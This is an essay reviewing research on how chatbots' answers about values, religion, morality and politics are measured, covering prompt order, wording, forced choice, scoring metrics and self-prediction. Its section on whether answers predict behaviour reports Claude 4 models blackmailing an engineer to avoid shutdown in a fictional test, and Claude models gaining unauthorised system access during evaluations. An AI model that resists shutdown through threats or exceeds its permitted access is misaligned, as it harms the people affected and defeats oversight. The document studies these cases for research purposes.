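*ChatGPT's interpretation of contested memoryscapes*, a study of historical memory, examines GPT-4o's answers to questions in Spanish and English about three sites connected with dictatorships: the Valley of the Fallen in Spain, the ESMA museum in Argentina and the monument to Salvador Allende in Chile. It found that the answers favored dominant, capitalist and government-aligned perspectives, often with far-right rhetoric, especially in Spanish. The difference between languages is a good reason to read the answers as cultural documents, because "ChatGPT's view" of a site is hard to identify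 if the politics of an answer depends on the language of the question.

In *Working with ChatGPT* (2026), Adrian Holliday, who studies communication between cultures, began by asking ChatGPT for a poem in the style of Wordsworth about the cup of coffee on his table. The result seemed competent, although ChatGPT had never seen the cup. The poem gives some evidence of what the model had learned about Wordsworth's style, but few readers would conclude from it that ChatGPT loves nature. The same caution applies to opinions that ChatGPT writes in the style of a policy report.

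Holliday then asked ChatGPT for an ethnographic description of an intercultural encounter at a British university. It invented a relaxed, joking British student, a quiet Chinese student who prepared carefully, and an Egyptian student who suggested sharing out the work. Holliday recognised stereotypes from older theories of national culture. When he asked for a version based on the work of Suresh Canagarajah, a linguist who studies how people adapt to one another across languages, ChatGPT described the same three students as flexible collaborators.

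He concluded that ChatGPT by default reproduces the dominant approach in his field, and that researchers often do the same. Here he reads the text as a document of academic culture, and his expertise makes the reading persuasive. But in places he slips into treating it as testimony. He writes that ChatGPT "consciously" uses vivid detail to suggest it was present at a scene, and he quotes its explanation that its default is to comply first and explain later if challenged. ChatGPT generated that explanation the same way it generated the three students, and the explanation may be no more factual than they are.

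### Whether a transcript has to be repeatable

Scientists often object that nobody can replicate an individual conversation. Spennemann makes a version of this point in *Children of AI* (2023), arguing that researchers should treat the original text as raw data and archive it, because replies vary and OpenAI was then deleting conversations after 30 days.

Defenders of interpretive work can reply that it doesn't aim at replication. When a historian interprets a letter from 1790, others check the interpretation by reading the same letter. In Holliday's kind of research, the person asking the questions is part of the data, so researchers would expect someone else's conversation to go differently.

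This is a good defence of using transcripts to prompt an author's thinking and of closely reading one particular text, but not of claims about what a chatbot tends to say. Bacchi's claim that the replies "tended to be" liberal is about frequency, so it needs repeated queries. The letter from 1790 is the only one its author wrote that day, whereas ChatGPT could have produced hundreds of alternative replies. Reading the replies as testimony would also require repeated queries.

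Repeating a question is also much easier with a chatbot than with a person. Spennemann notes that a person who hears the same question twice will wonder what was wrong with the first answer. A researcher using ChatGPT can just regenerate the reply. Someone doing interpretive work could read ten versions side by side and interpret the differences.

Readers need a full record of a conversation to check how it was interpreted, even when the work doesn't need to be repeatable. Spennemann found that some papers on ChatGPT printed whole conversations or supplied them separately, while others gave extracts or no text. Under his protocol, authors save the version, the date, the start and end times, and every regenerated answer. He followed it for *Will generative AI affect how cultural heritage will be being managed*, depositing the full text of his conversations with four models. Holliday considers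 his questions part of the data but prints only some of them, for lack of space.

Bacchi's article shows why a complete archive matters. She says she gives the reply about childhood obesity in full, but later quotes its description of obesity as a "multifaceted health challenge", a phrase that isn't in the reply she printed. She may have asked the question twice and mixed up the versions, but readers can't check this without the archive.

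It would also help to know what an author thought before consulting the chatbot. *Hybrid interpretation with generative AI* presents a procedure called "A Duo with ChatGPT", in which people alternate between interpreting material alone and discussing it with ChatGPT. A record of both steps shows where the interpretation changed, which a published dialogue usually doesn't.

### Which faith the models favour

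Asking many models many questions avoids relying on a single transcript, but researchers still have to interpret the answers. In May 2026, a consortium of researchers from Brigham Young University, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva released three papers on AI and religion. Christianity Daily covered their tests of 14 models under the headline *Study finds AI models most favor agnosticism*. Religion News Service covered the same research under the headline *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say*, and reported that the models "somewhat disfavored" agnostics.

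The paper on conversion, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), supports the second headline better. The researchers wrote to 20 models, posing as someone who had belonged to one faith all their life, felt drawn to another, and wanted to hear the model's thoughts. They covered every ordered pair of 14 religious and non-religious identities, which gave 182 conversions per model. GPT-5.4 rated each reply from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it).

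For each faith, the researchers subtracted the average rating for leaving it from the average rating for joining it. In an invented example, agnosticism scores 5.2 for joining and 5.6 for leaving, while Catholicism scores 4.9 and 4.0. Agnosticism has the higher score for joining, but its difference is −0.4, against +0.9 for Catholicism. In the study's results, models supported both joining and leaving agnosticism, and its difference was among the three lowest. A reporter who looked only at support for joining could have got the opposite impression, though it's unclear whether that explains the headline.

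Israelsen and colleagues decline to say whether the differences amount to religious bias. A warning about joining the Jehovah's Witnesses, the least favoured group, may reflect its practice of shunning former members. Averages also hide disagreement between models. Buddhism came out almost neutral because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it while four other models strongly disfavoured it. So even the headline finding about Catholicism describes a pattern in replies to one kind of question, not a faith that the models hold.

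### How an omission became a bias

The consortium's other main finding was that models leave religion out. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026), Wingate, Carty and colleagues asked 27 models 150 questions, once each. Few of the questions mentioned religion. Typical ones asked how to forgive someone or save a marriage after an affair. Axios reports in *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) that the published benchmark results included 14 of the models, which is why news reports give that number.

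Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers, giving full marks for any reference to a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader, and zero otherwise. On average, models mentioned religion in about 8% of answers.

Every answer leaves something out, so the researchers needed a standard for which omissions count. They asked 1,125 Americans to imagine each question coming up between two ordinary people, and to rate whether they would expect the answer to refer to religion, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The average was around 3, or "maybe". The researchers describe people as having "expected" religious content when a question averaged 3 or more. They didn't ask what people wanted from a chatbot, and someone may expect a neighbour to mention God without wanting ChatGPT to do so.

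The selection of questions widened the gap between the survey and the models. The team first told a language model to filter questions from real chats, keeping those for which a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion or a similar framework. They then narrowed a set of 343 questions to the 150 where the survey and the models differed most. Models also generally avoided religion across the larger set, so the gap is real, but its size on the final 150 is weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

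Two examples in the paper show how the scoring worked. GPT-5.4 answered "How old is the universe?" with the scientific estimate of 13.8 billion years and scored zero because it didn't mention creation stories or the debate between science and religion. Many religious people would accept that answer as complete. When asked what to do about a year of mistakes, it suggested talking to a therapist, counsellor, "spiritual advisor" or mentor. The paper presents this answer as containing no religion, although a spiritual advisor arguably counts as a religious leader under the paper's own rules.

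The paper is also inconsistent about when models leave out religion. Its abstract says they are more likely to mention religion when answering abstract questions than practical ones, such as those about grief. But its results section lists grief among the topics with higher scores, and Axios reports 16% for grief and 5% for ethics.

Wingate and colleagues write that they don't consider their results evidence of anti-religious bias. BYU's announcement is much less careful. Its headline says that all major models "ignore" faith, and it quotes a member of the consortium on what happens when AI "actively excludes" religious voices. The data show only that these versions seldom brought up religion unprompted in answer to these questions. To show that models single out religion, the researchers would have to score the answers in the same way for other things people might expect, such as philosophy,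 literature or local customs.

Whether the models should mention religion more often depends on whose wishes count. The more religious respondents were, the more they expected religion to be mentioned, so a single rate won't suit everyone. Wingate and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could offer religious support as one option or ask whether the user wants it. Their scoring doesn't measure how well a model does this. A chatbot would get full marks for telling a widow that prayer was useless, and could get zero for gently asking what had comforted her in the past.

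## How the way of asking shapes the answer

The vitamin D study and the study of how often chatbots mention religion both asked each model each question only once. Repeating the questions would have shown how much the answers vary by chance. Researchers also choose the order of the options, the wording, the language and the model version, and any of these choices can change a result. Their measured effects range from negligible to large enough to reverse a conclusion.

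### The trolley problem, 1,000 times

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. A utilitarian would save the five in both cases, while many people would pull the lever but refuse to push the man.

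Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, put each dilemma 1,000 times to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini. o1-mini works through a problem in steps before it answers. The first prompt began with "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and then gave instructions to answer only yes or no and to give the number of people who would die. The footbridge prompt had the same form.

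| Answer | GPT-4o, trolley | o1-mini, trolley | GPT-4o, footbridge | o1-mini, footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 41.5% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 40.1% |
| No | 30.7% | 0.0% | 89.0% | 19.4% |
| Other, such as a remark that the choice is complex | 26.1% | 0.7% | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| Refusal | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 33.1% |

A team that asked GPT-4o once whether to pull the lever would have had a 41.5% chance of being told to pull it, a 30.7% chance of being told not to, and a 26.1% chance of getting an answer that didn't take sides. If two teams had each asked once and reported the answer accurately, their reports would have differed about two times out of three. With o1-mini, asking once would almost always have been enough. But a team that asks only once can't tell whether a model's answers vary as much as GPT-4o's or as little as o1-mini's.

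Repeating a question makes the estimate more precise, but only slowly. If a share p of a model's answers are "yes", the 95% margin of error after n repetitions is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For GPT-4o and 20 repetitions, that is 1.96 × √(0.415 × 0.585/20) = 0.216, or about 22 percentage points. Most teams using 20 repetitions would therefore report a figure between 20% and 63%, and in about a quarter of the studies "no" would outnumber "yes". The margin falls to about 10 points with 100 repetitions and about 3 with 1,000.

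In the tests reported in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026), the simplest comparison with human data became stable only after about 100 answers per question. Many published studies collected far fewer. Of the 25 earlier papers it lists that used surveys to study the values of language models, seven drew one answer per question and only four drew 100.

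Repeating a prompt 1,000 times measures only the response to that prompt. Pfeffer and colleagues used a single wording for each dilemma and acknowledge that they didn't test others. In both prompts "yes" was the utilitarian answer, so a model that tended to say "yes" would look more utilitarian than it was. Such a tendency can't explain all the answers, because GPT-4o never said yes to pushing the man. Also asking "Should I leave the lever alone?" would have shown how much it affected the results.

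### A model that always picks "A"

The order of the options can make a model appear to have an opinion it doesn't have. Suppose a model always picks option A, whatever that option says, and a researcher asks it 100 times whether freedom or equality matters more. If freedom is always option A, the model will choose freedom all 100 times.

| Options as printed | The model's answers | Apparent opinion |
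|---|---|---|
| A. Freedom; B. Equality | "A" 100 times | Freedom matters more |
| A. Equality; B. Freedom | "A" 100 times | Equality matters more |
| Each order 50 times | Freedom 50 times, equality 50 times | No preference |

A researcher who uses one order will see a perfectly consistent answer, and further repetitions will only make it look firmer.

Real models have come close to this. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from a US Census Bureau survey, on topics such as sex, employment and health insurance. They recorded the probability of each answer letter and repeated the questions with the options in different orders. They defined a model's "A-bias" as its average probability of choosing "A" across all orders, minus the probability it would have if the letter made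 no difference. With two options, a model that chose "A" 80% of the time would have an A-bias of 0.3 (0.8 minus 0.5).

All the models had a substantial bias towards the option labelled "A", especially the small ones. Once the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, models without post-training gave almost evenly spread answers to every question, as if choosing at random. Post-trained models varied more. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

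A model has no sex or health insurance, so near-random answers to these questions are not a failure. But they show that the differences between models in the first round came mostly from the letters and order of the answer options. A researcher could easily have mistaken those differences for differences in outlook.

The same mistake affected research on the Moral Machine, an experiment that asks whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto had adapted it for language models and reported their moral preferences. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the test on Llama 2 7B, a small model, and at first got nearly the same results. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of the model's preferences reversed.

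With the new labels, the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. Its answers should therefore have shown no moral preferences, but the original scenarios were unbalanced. For example, the first option favoured pets over humans in about three-quarters of the relevant scenarios, so a model that always picked the second would seem to favour humans.

Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and tried 16 versions of the prompt on four open models. The largest, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.61% of scenarios. They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgements "cannot be upheld", which is too sweeping for some preferences. They also tested whether models gave the same answer to three versions of the prompt when the two options differed in one respect. A model that answered at random would fail this test 75% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B failed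 70% of the time when the options differed in gender, but only 22% when they differed in the number of lives saved and 16% when the choice was between humans and pets.

Models' overall priorities can also be steadier than their individual choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that swapping the patients' positions often changed which patient the models chose for a transplant, but didn't clearly change which attributes they prioritised.

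Researchers usually try to correct for the order of the answer options by asking in both orders and averaging the scores. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) does this with a moral questionnaire, using one scale on which 1 is low and another on which 1 is high. The researchers say they can't tell which set of scores is closer to the model's actual profile. The average may not be closer either. If a model rates loyalty 5 out of 6 on one scale and 2 on the other, the average is 3.5, a score the model never gave.

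Some studies still present the answer options in a single order. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, gave 20 models 224 scenarios, each with two defensible options. They counted how often a model chose the more secular option or the more "emancipative" one, which favours personal autonomy and equality. They kept the order fixed because a pilot had found that it had no substantial effect, but they no longer have the details of that pilot. In 129 of the 141 scenarios that they could classify automatically, the option they counted came second. A model that always picked the second option would therefore look very secular and emancipative.

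Didenko and colleagues asked each question at least 30 times at temperature 0, and a typical model gave the same answer 99.5% of the time. They would have learned much more by swapping the options in half of those repetitions. They also cite an analysis in which increasing the number of repetitions from one to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

### Yes and no in newer models

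Order and labels still affect the newest models' answers, but those answers are far from random. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) draws on 1.35 million answers to 20 moral dilemmas from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, tested in 23 configurations with different reasoning settings.

Someone who answers yes to "Do you approve?" should answer no to "Do you oppose?" If a model answers no to both, it may favour the word "no", favour the option in a certain position, or tend to reject whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these explanations by independently varying the verb, the order of the options and their labels.

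Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off showed the largest effect on the usual test. It was on average 91 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action when that required saying "yes" than when it required saying "no". The word accounted for 70 of those points and the position for 21. GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off would have passed the same test, with a difference of 8 points that could easily be chance. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, GPT-5.6-Luna was 42 points more likely to endorse an action if that meant affirming the question.

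Every configuration had at least one bias of this kind, though Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting had only small ones. Huang also had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales, using 24 combinations of scale and wording. These ratings changed much less with the format. When the models wrote a decision in their own words and another model classified it, the results closely matched the ratings (median correlation 0.87). The newer models therefore have fairly stable leanings on these dilemmas, which a yes-or-no question can hide.

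### Forcing a choice

Pfeffer and colleagues asked for a plain yes or no, but GPT-4o didn't give one in more than a quarter of its answers about the lever. Other researchers have pushed models harder to answer. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 papers that had given language models the Political Compass Test, including a widely publicised 2023 paper on ChatGPT's liberal bias. The test has 62 propositions and four possible answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of the 12 papers used prompts meant to make the model choose one of the four.

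In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues left this instruction out. Three of the four GPT versions they tested never gave a valid answer, and the fourth gave only one. In a sample of 100 invalid answers from ten models, the model argued for both sides in 63 and refused to answer in only six. The researchers also tried increasingly forceful instructions, ending with "or I will lose my job and my grandmother will die". The two GPT-4 versions still gave hardly any valid answers, while GPT-3.5 gave them at least 80% of the time. If a model takes sides only under such pressure, the side it takes is weak evidence of what it says by default.

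The researchers next had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B argue for a position in free text, for example in a blog post. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition. This suggests that part of the change came from a general tendency to agree in one format or disagree in the other, and had little to do with politics. Both models are now obsolete, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but forced choice has caused similar problems since.

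A paper by Mazeika and others used forced choices to argue that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than lives in others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared the same 11 countries using two rating scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale without a neutral option. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option every time.

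Khan and colleagues argue that answers like these are largely a product of the format. But a model that broke ties at random wouldn't have produced a clear ranking. GPT-4o may have a slight preference that appears only when it has to choose, or post-training may have taught it to give a neutral answer whenever one is available. Which format is more informative depends on how people will use the model. Forcing a choice is more informative for software that allocates scarce aid, which has to put someone first, than for a chatbot that discusses foreign policy and can decline to rank lives.

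Researchers still dispute whether forced choice inflates or shrinks a model's apparent values. In their review of the dispute, Didenko and colleagues cite the near-random answers found by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues as evidence that it shrinks them, and a study by Kabir and others as evidence that it inflates them. But as Didenko's team describes that study, it found stronger cultural effects after the fixed options were removed, which would also mean that forced choice shrinks apparent values. They also mention a spot check that is better evidence of inflation, in which five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 were balanced. GPT-4o's ranking of lives also suggests inflation.

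Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues balanced the order of the options within a forced choice, but didn't compare forced choice with free text. Both effects could be real, since forcing a choice exaggerates a slight leaning in a model that would otherwise stay neutral, while a strong preference for a particular option letter or position can hide a leaning that exists.

### Wording, role and language

Röttger and colleagues also put the 62 propositions to GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B in ten almost identical wordings. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 propositions and Mistral on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across the ten wordings, each model's overall score moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian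 quarter throughout, but their exact position within it depended on the wording.

Questionnaires for people often include items with opposite meanings, because some respondents agree with almost anything. Someone who agrees with "I enjoy parties" should disagree with "I avoid parties". Didenko and colleagues cite a test by Meyer and others of 56 models on 29 questionnaires. In people, scores on the two kinds of item correlated at between −0.69 and −0.82. In the models they correlated at between 0.61 and 0.81, so a model that agreed with one kind of item tended to agree with its opposite too. On a questionnaire without opposite items, this tendency would look like a consistent trait.

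The model's role in a scenario can also affect its answers. In *GYROval*, models chose the secular or emancipative option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but only 57% of the time when acting on a user's behalf. Each role had its own scenarios, which may explain part of this gap. Some models varied much more between roles than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied by about 11 percentage points on each of the two value scales, while A-vibe, a Russian model, varied by 39 points on one and 50 on the other.

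Language made much less difference. Eleven of the models answered the same scenarios in Russian, and their scores moved by an average of 2.9 points on one scale and 3.6 on the other. No single model's shift was statistically significant once the researchers treated each scenario as one observation and corrected for the number of comparisons. But in an earlier study with shorter questions, Didenko and colleagues found that one model's answers in different languages often differed more than different models' answers in the same language. The study of sites linked to dictatorships also found political differences between GPT-4o's answers in Spanish and English. Researchers therefore need to check how language affects answers to their own questions.

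### Reasoning and model version

Pfeffer and colleagues describe the move from GPT-4o to o1-mini as a utilitarian shift in ChatGPT, and ask whether better logical reasoning caused it. "Yes" answers rose by 58 percentage points in the lever dilemma and from none to 40% in the footbridge dilemma. The footbridge figure is 60% excluding o1-mini's refusals, which Pfeffer and colleagues attribute to filters against violent content. But comparing these two models can't show whether reasoning caused the shift, because they also differ in size and training.

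A better-controlled test is to switch reasoning on and off in the same model. Didenko and colleagues did this with five models, which made the same choice with and without it 90% to 97% of the time. In Huang's study, maximum reasoning moved Claude Opus 5's stance on the dilemmas by only 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. In these newer models, at least, reasoning before answering doesn't produce a shift like the one in the trolley study, so other differences between GPT-4o and o1-mini may explain much of that shift.

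Reasoning mattered more in a test of older models. Khan and colleagues had five models from 2024 compare versions of job applicants' cover letters that expressed different cultural values. Asking for an explanation before the rating significantly changed the results for three of six cultural dimensions, with the largest effect on long-term versus short-term thinking. It made almost no difference to ratings of letters that expressed different attitudes to hierarchy. The task may matter as much as the age of the models, because a small shift in judgment can change a rating on a scale without changing a choice between two options.

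A new version doesn't always bring a large change. On the medical dilemmas, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol mostly made the same recommendations as GPT-5.2. Since the size of the change is hard to predict, a finding about one version needs retesting before anyone applies it to the next. Pfeffer and colleagues likewise call any such assessment a "temporal snapshot".

### Two ways to score agreement with people

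Researchers commonly use either of two scores to compare a model's answers with a population's, and the choice of score can change which model looks closer.

Mean-squared distance measures how far the model's average answers are from people's. The researcher converts all answers to a scale from 0 to 1, squares the difference between the two averages on each question, and averages the squares over all questions.

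Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares how often a model and people give each answer. For one question, it is the sum over all options of p × ln(p/q), where p is the option's share of the model's answers and q its share of people's answers. It is zero when the shares are identical and rises steeply when a model often gives an answer that people rarely give.

In the invented example below, a country is deeply divided over a question with three possible answers.

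| | Disagree (0) | Neutral (0.5) | Agree (1) | Average | Squared distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0.50 | | |
| Model X | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.50 | 0 | 1.76 |
| Model Y | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.65 | 0.0225 | 0.05 |

Model X is a perfect match by squared distance, although it nearly always gives the answer people choose least. Model Y is much closer when the measure is KL divergence.

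Libovický found such conflicts in real data. Four small open models answered 143 questions adapted from the World Values Survey, in one set of runs at the equivalent of temperature 0 and in another with sampling at temperature 0.7. When Llama 3 answered with only a number, sampling reduced the mean-squared distance between its answers and Americans' answers from 0.098 to 0.073, but raised the KL divergence from 1.71 to 2.99. Sampling therefore made the model look more American by the first score and less American by the second.

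The effect of a prompt also depended on the sampling settings. When Libovický sampled Mistral's answers, asking it to justify each answer first roughly halved its mean-squared distance from Americans, from 0.041 to 0.022, which is about as close as some Western countries are to one another. At the equivalent of temperature 0, the same request doubled the distance, from 0.094 to 0.188. Germany and Iran, the furthest apart of the six countries in the study, were separated by only 0.069. Larger models may be less sensitive to temperature, since Didenko and colleagues found that it had no significant effect in any of the 11 models they tested for it.

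Both scores treat each question separately, so they ignore how opinions go together. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society are also more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how much these links differed between the models' answers and people's. The set-up that worked best for Mistral on the other two scores did poorly on this one. Its distance from Americans was 1.62, while the distances between countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

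Random answers can look like agreement with a group. If a model answers a yes-or-no question at random, its KL divergence is 0 from a group that splits 50 to 50 and 0.51 from one that splits 90 to 10. The model will seem to represent the evenly divided group, whatever the question is about. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in large opinion surveys as well as in the census questions. They think it partly explains an earlier finding that models without post-training best matched people who were moderate, poorer, and Protestant or Catholic, since those groups had the most evenly divided answers.

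### Where models are consistent

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion. They used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to compare each model's answers across rewordings, related questions, translations into four languages, and multiple-choice and free-text formats. GPT-4o and open models with at least 34 billion parameters were fairly consistent on all four measures. The team also tested people on rewordings and related questions, and the models were at least as consistent as the human participants.

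The models' consistency depended heavily on the topic. They gave consistent answers about women's rights, income inequality and uncontroversial subjects such as Thanksgiving, but not about euthanasia or religious freedom. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and about 0.46 is the worst possible score, Llama 3 70B scored 0 for women's rights and about 0.4 for euthanasia. Some of this variation is reasonable, because a person can consider euthanasia wrong and still want it to be legal. The human participants were also less consistent on some topics than others, and they averaged 0.29, compared with 0.19 for Llama 3.

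The comparison with people covered only controversial American topics in English, and GPT-4 wrote the questions. The results still cast doubt on the idea that language models have no stable answers to moral questions. They differ from those of Röttger and colleagues partly because Moore and colleagues tested larger models, and partly because the two studies measured consistency differently. Moore and colleagues calculated how far answers shifted on average, whereas Röttger and colleagues counted every proposition on which any two of ten wordings led to opposite answers.

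Models can also keep their rank even when their scores change. In *GYROval*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second out of 20 on both value scales in all four roles, while GPT-5 stayed in the bottom quarter on the emancipative scale. Models in the middle moved by as many as 14 places. The data are therefore enough to conclude that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose emancipative options more often than GPT-5, but not to rank two models from the middle of the table. Even the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 may partly reflect a preference for whichever option came second, a possibility the researchers could have ruled out by swapping the order of the options.

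## Whether a chatbot's answers predict its behaviour

A chatbot could give the same answer in every wording, order and language and still act differently when carrying out a task. But for many chatbots, answering questions is the task. If a parent asks about vitamin D and the reply leaves out the advice to seek urgent care, the researcher has observed the failure directly.

### When the answer is the behaviour

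A good defence of many chatbot-as-respondent studies is that a public chatbot may do little except write replies, whereas a person's survey answers stand in for what the person does elsewhere. As with medical audits, this defence works best when the researcher's questions, model version, system prompt and settings match those of real users.

A model's usual reply can predict what the next user will read. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) put 2,262 requests for advice to 25 models, 20 times each at temperature 1. Even on dilemmas that divided people equally, more than 91% of a model's replies, on average, recommended the same action. The researchers had told the models to commit to one course of action, which real users don't usually do, so replies to real users may be less decisive.

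Many models now also work as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks, and the advice they give is weaker evidence of how they will act in that role. In one fictional test, an AI agent reads a company's email and learns that it will soon be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to gaps in the models' safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. Such training had been enough when people used models mainly for chat. A researcher who only asked Claude 4 for advice would have tested it only in the setting that its safety training covered well.

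Similar problems have occurred outside fiction. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and an outside company's misconfigured test environment had given them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Asking a model whether hacking is wrong is unlikely to reveal either problem.

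An ordinary conversation can involve a value that nobody names. In one scenario from Taubenfeld and colleagues' study, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. The people in the study unanimously preferred to wait, while Grok 4 advised booking. A model could give that advice and still agree, when asked, that people should think before they act.

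### Self-description compared with advice

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared these two kinds of answer. They took 260 statements from psychological questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and kept the 155 that could describe a way of advising people. They changed a statement about imagining yourself in another person's place when upset, for example, into a recommendation that upset people do this.

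Google's Gemini 3 then wrote 16 scenarios for each statement, each with one action that fitted the statement and one that opposed it. Three people checked that each scenario tested its statement, and ten others chose the better action. The 25 models rated their agreement with the statements from 1 to 7 and responded to the scenarios in their own words. Another model sorted these responses by the action they recommended.

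For the comparison, the researchers used only scenarios on which fewer than 70% of people agreed. It shouldn't count as a contradiction if a model generally recommends seeing the other person's side but sensibly advises against it when that person's view is harmful.

All 25 models rated themselves below 4 for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the scenarios. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait were often no more likely than other models to recommend actions that showed it.

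The mismatch on impulsiveness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two scales have no common midpoint. People were divided on these scenarios, so a model that recommends the impulsive action 55% of the time may be close to the average person, who might also describe themselves as fairly cautious. The failure to predict how models rank against each other doesn't depend on a midpoint, so it is a more serious problem for studies that use a questionnaire to decide which chatbot is more empathetic or more cautious.

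The comparison is between two sets of chatbot answers, so the results don't undermine the defence that an answer can itself be the behaviour being studied. They suggest that researchers interested in a chatbot's advice should ask it for advice rather than rely on its descriptions of the advice it gives.

In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to make self-description more realistic. They collected 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, online forums or an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each. Then they asked 44 models how similar each reply was to their "own thoughts". The models gave higher ratings to replies linked to benevolence, security and self-direction than to those linked to tradition, power and achievement. These questions are better than abstract ones about character, but the ratings are still self-descriptions.

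The team also found that it is hard to tell which value a text expresses. They surveyed people and linked a reply to a value such as tradition only if people who scored high on that value were more likely to say the reply matched their own thoughts. When they had GPT-4o write replies meant to express a particular value, only 11.25% passed this test. A researcher who reads a chatbot's answer and labels it "benevolent" could easily make the same kind of mistake.

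### How well models predict themselves

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 model set-ups from six developers to predict their own behaviour on nine existing tests. The tests covered problems such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks.

One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The researchers calculated this rate for each of many academic subjects and correlated the results with the rates the model had predicted. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose exactly in step with the measured rates, and 0 would mean that they did not help identify which subjects had higher rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give way in any subject, and a constant prediction like this scores 0.

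The researchers averaged the correlations over all usable combinations of model and test.

| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The same, after it saw its record in other situations | +0.19 |
| The same, after it saw the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model's account of "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | +0.28 |
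| Other models' accounts of themselves, averaged, with the same questions | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | +0.53 |

The researchers therefore found the +0.24 correlation under favourable conditions, in which the model could read the questions they had used to measure its behaviour. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 6% of the variation (0.24²). Without the questions, a model's description of itself barely predicted its behaviour.

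The comparison with +0.35 is easy to misread because that figure comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels out some of the errors in each. If n equally variable predictions each correlate with the behaviour at r and with one another at c, their average correlates with the behaviour at r × √(n/(1 + (n − 1)c)). For example, if ten models' predictions each correlate with the behaviour at 0.25 and with one another at 0.5, their average correlates with it at 0.34.

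When Blandfort and Pawar compared individual models, a model's answers correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with another model's. A model's description of itself was therefore almost as accurate for another model as for itself. If a chatbot writes "I would not give in to pressure", the statement mostly reflects what models have learned to write about AI assistants.

On tests where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, the models also predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower after seeing the exact questions. Studies that ask a chatbot whether it would deceive or discriminate may therefore get an answer that is both generic and optimistic.

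The larger, more advanced models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour, though the data can't rule out a small improvement. Training models on records of their own behaviour helped only with narrow predictions. It also changed how they behaved, so a model could partly be describing how it behaved before the training.

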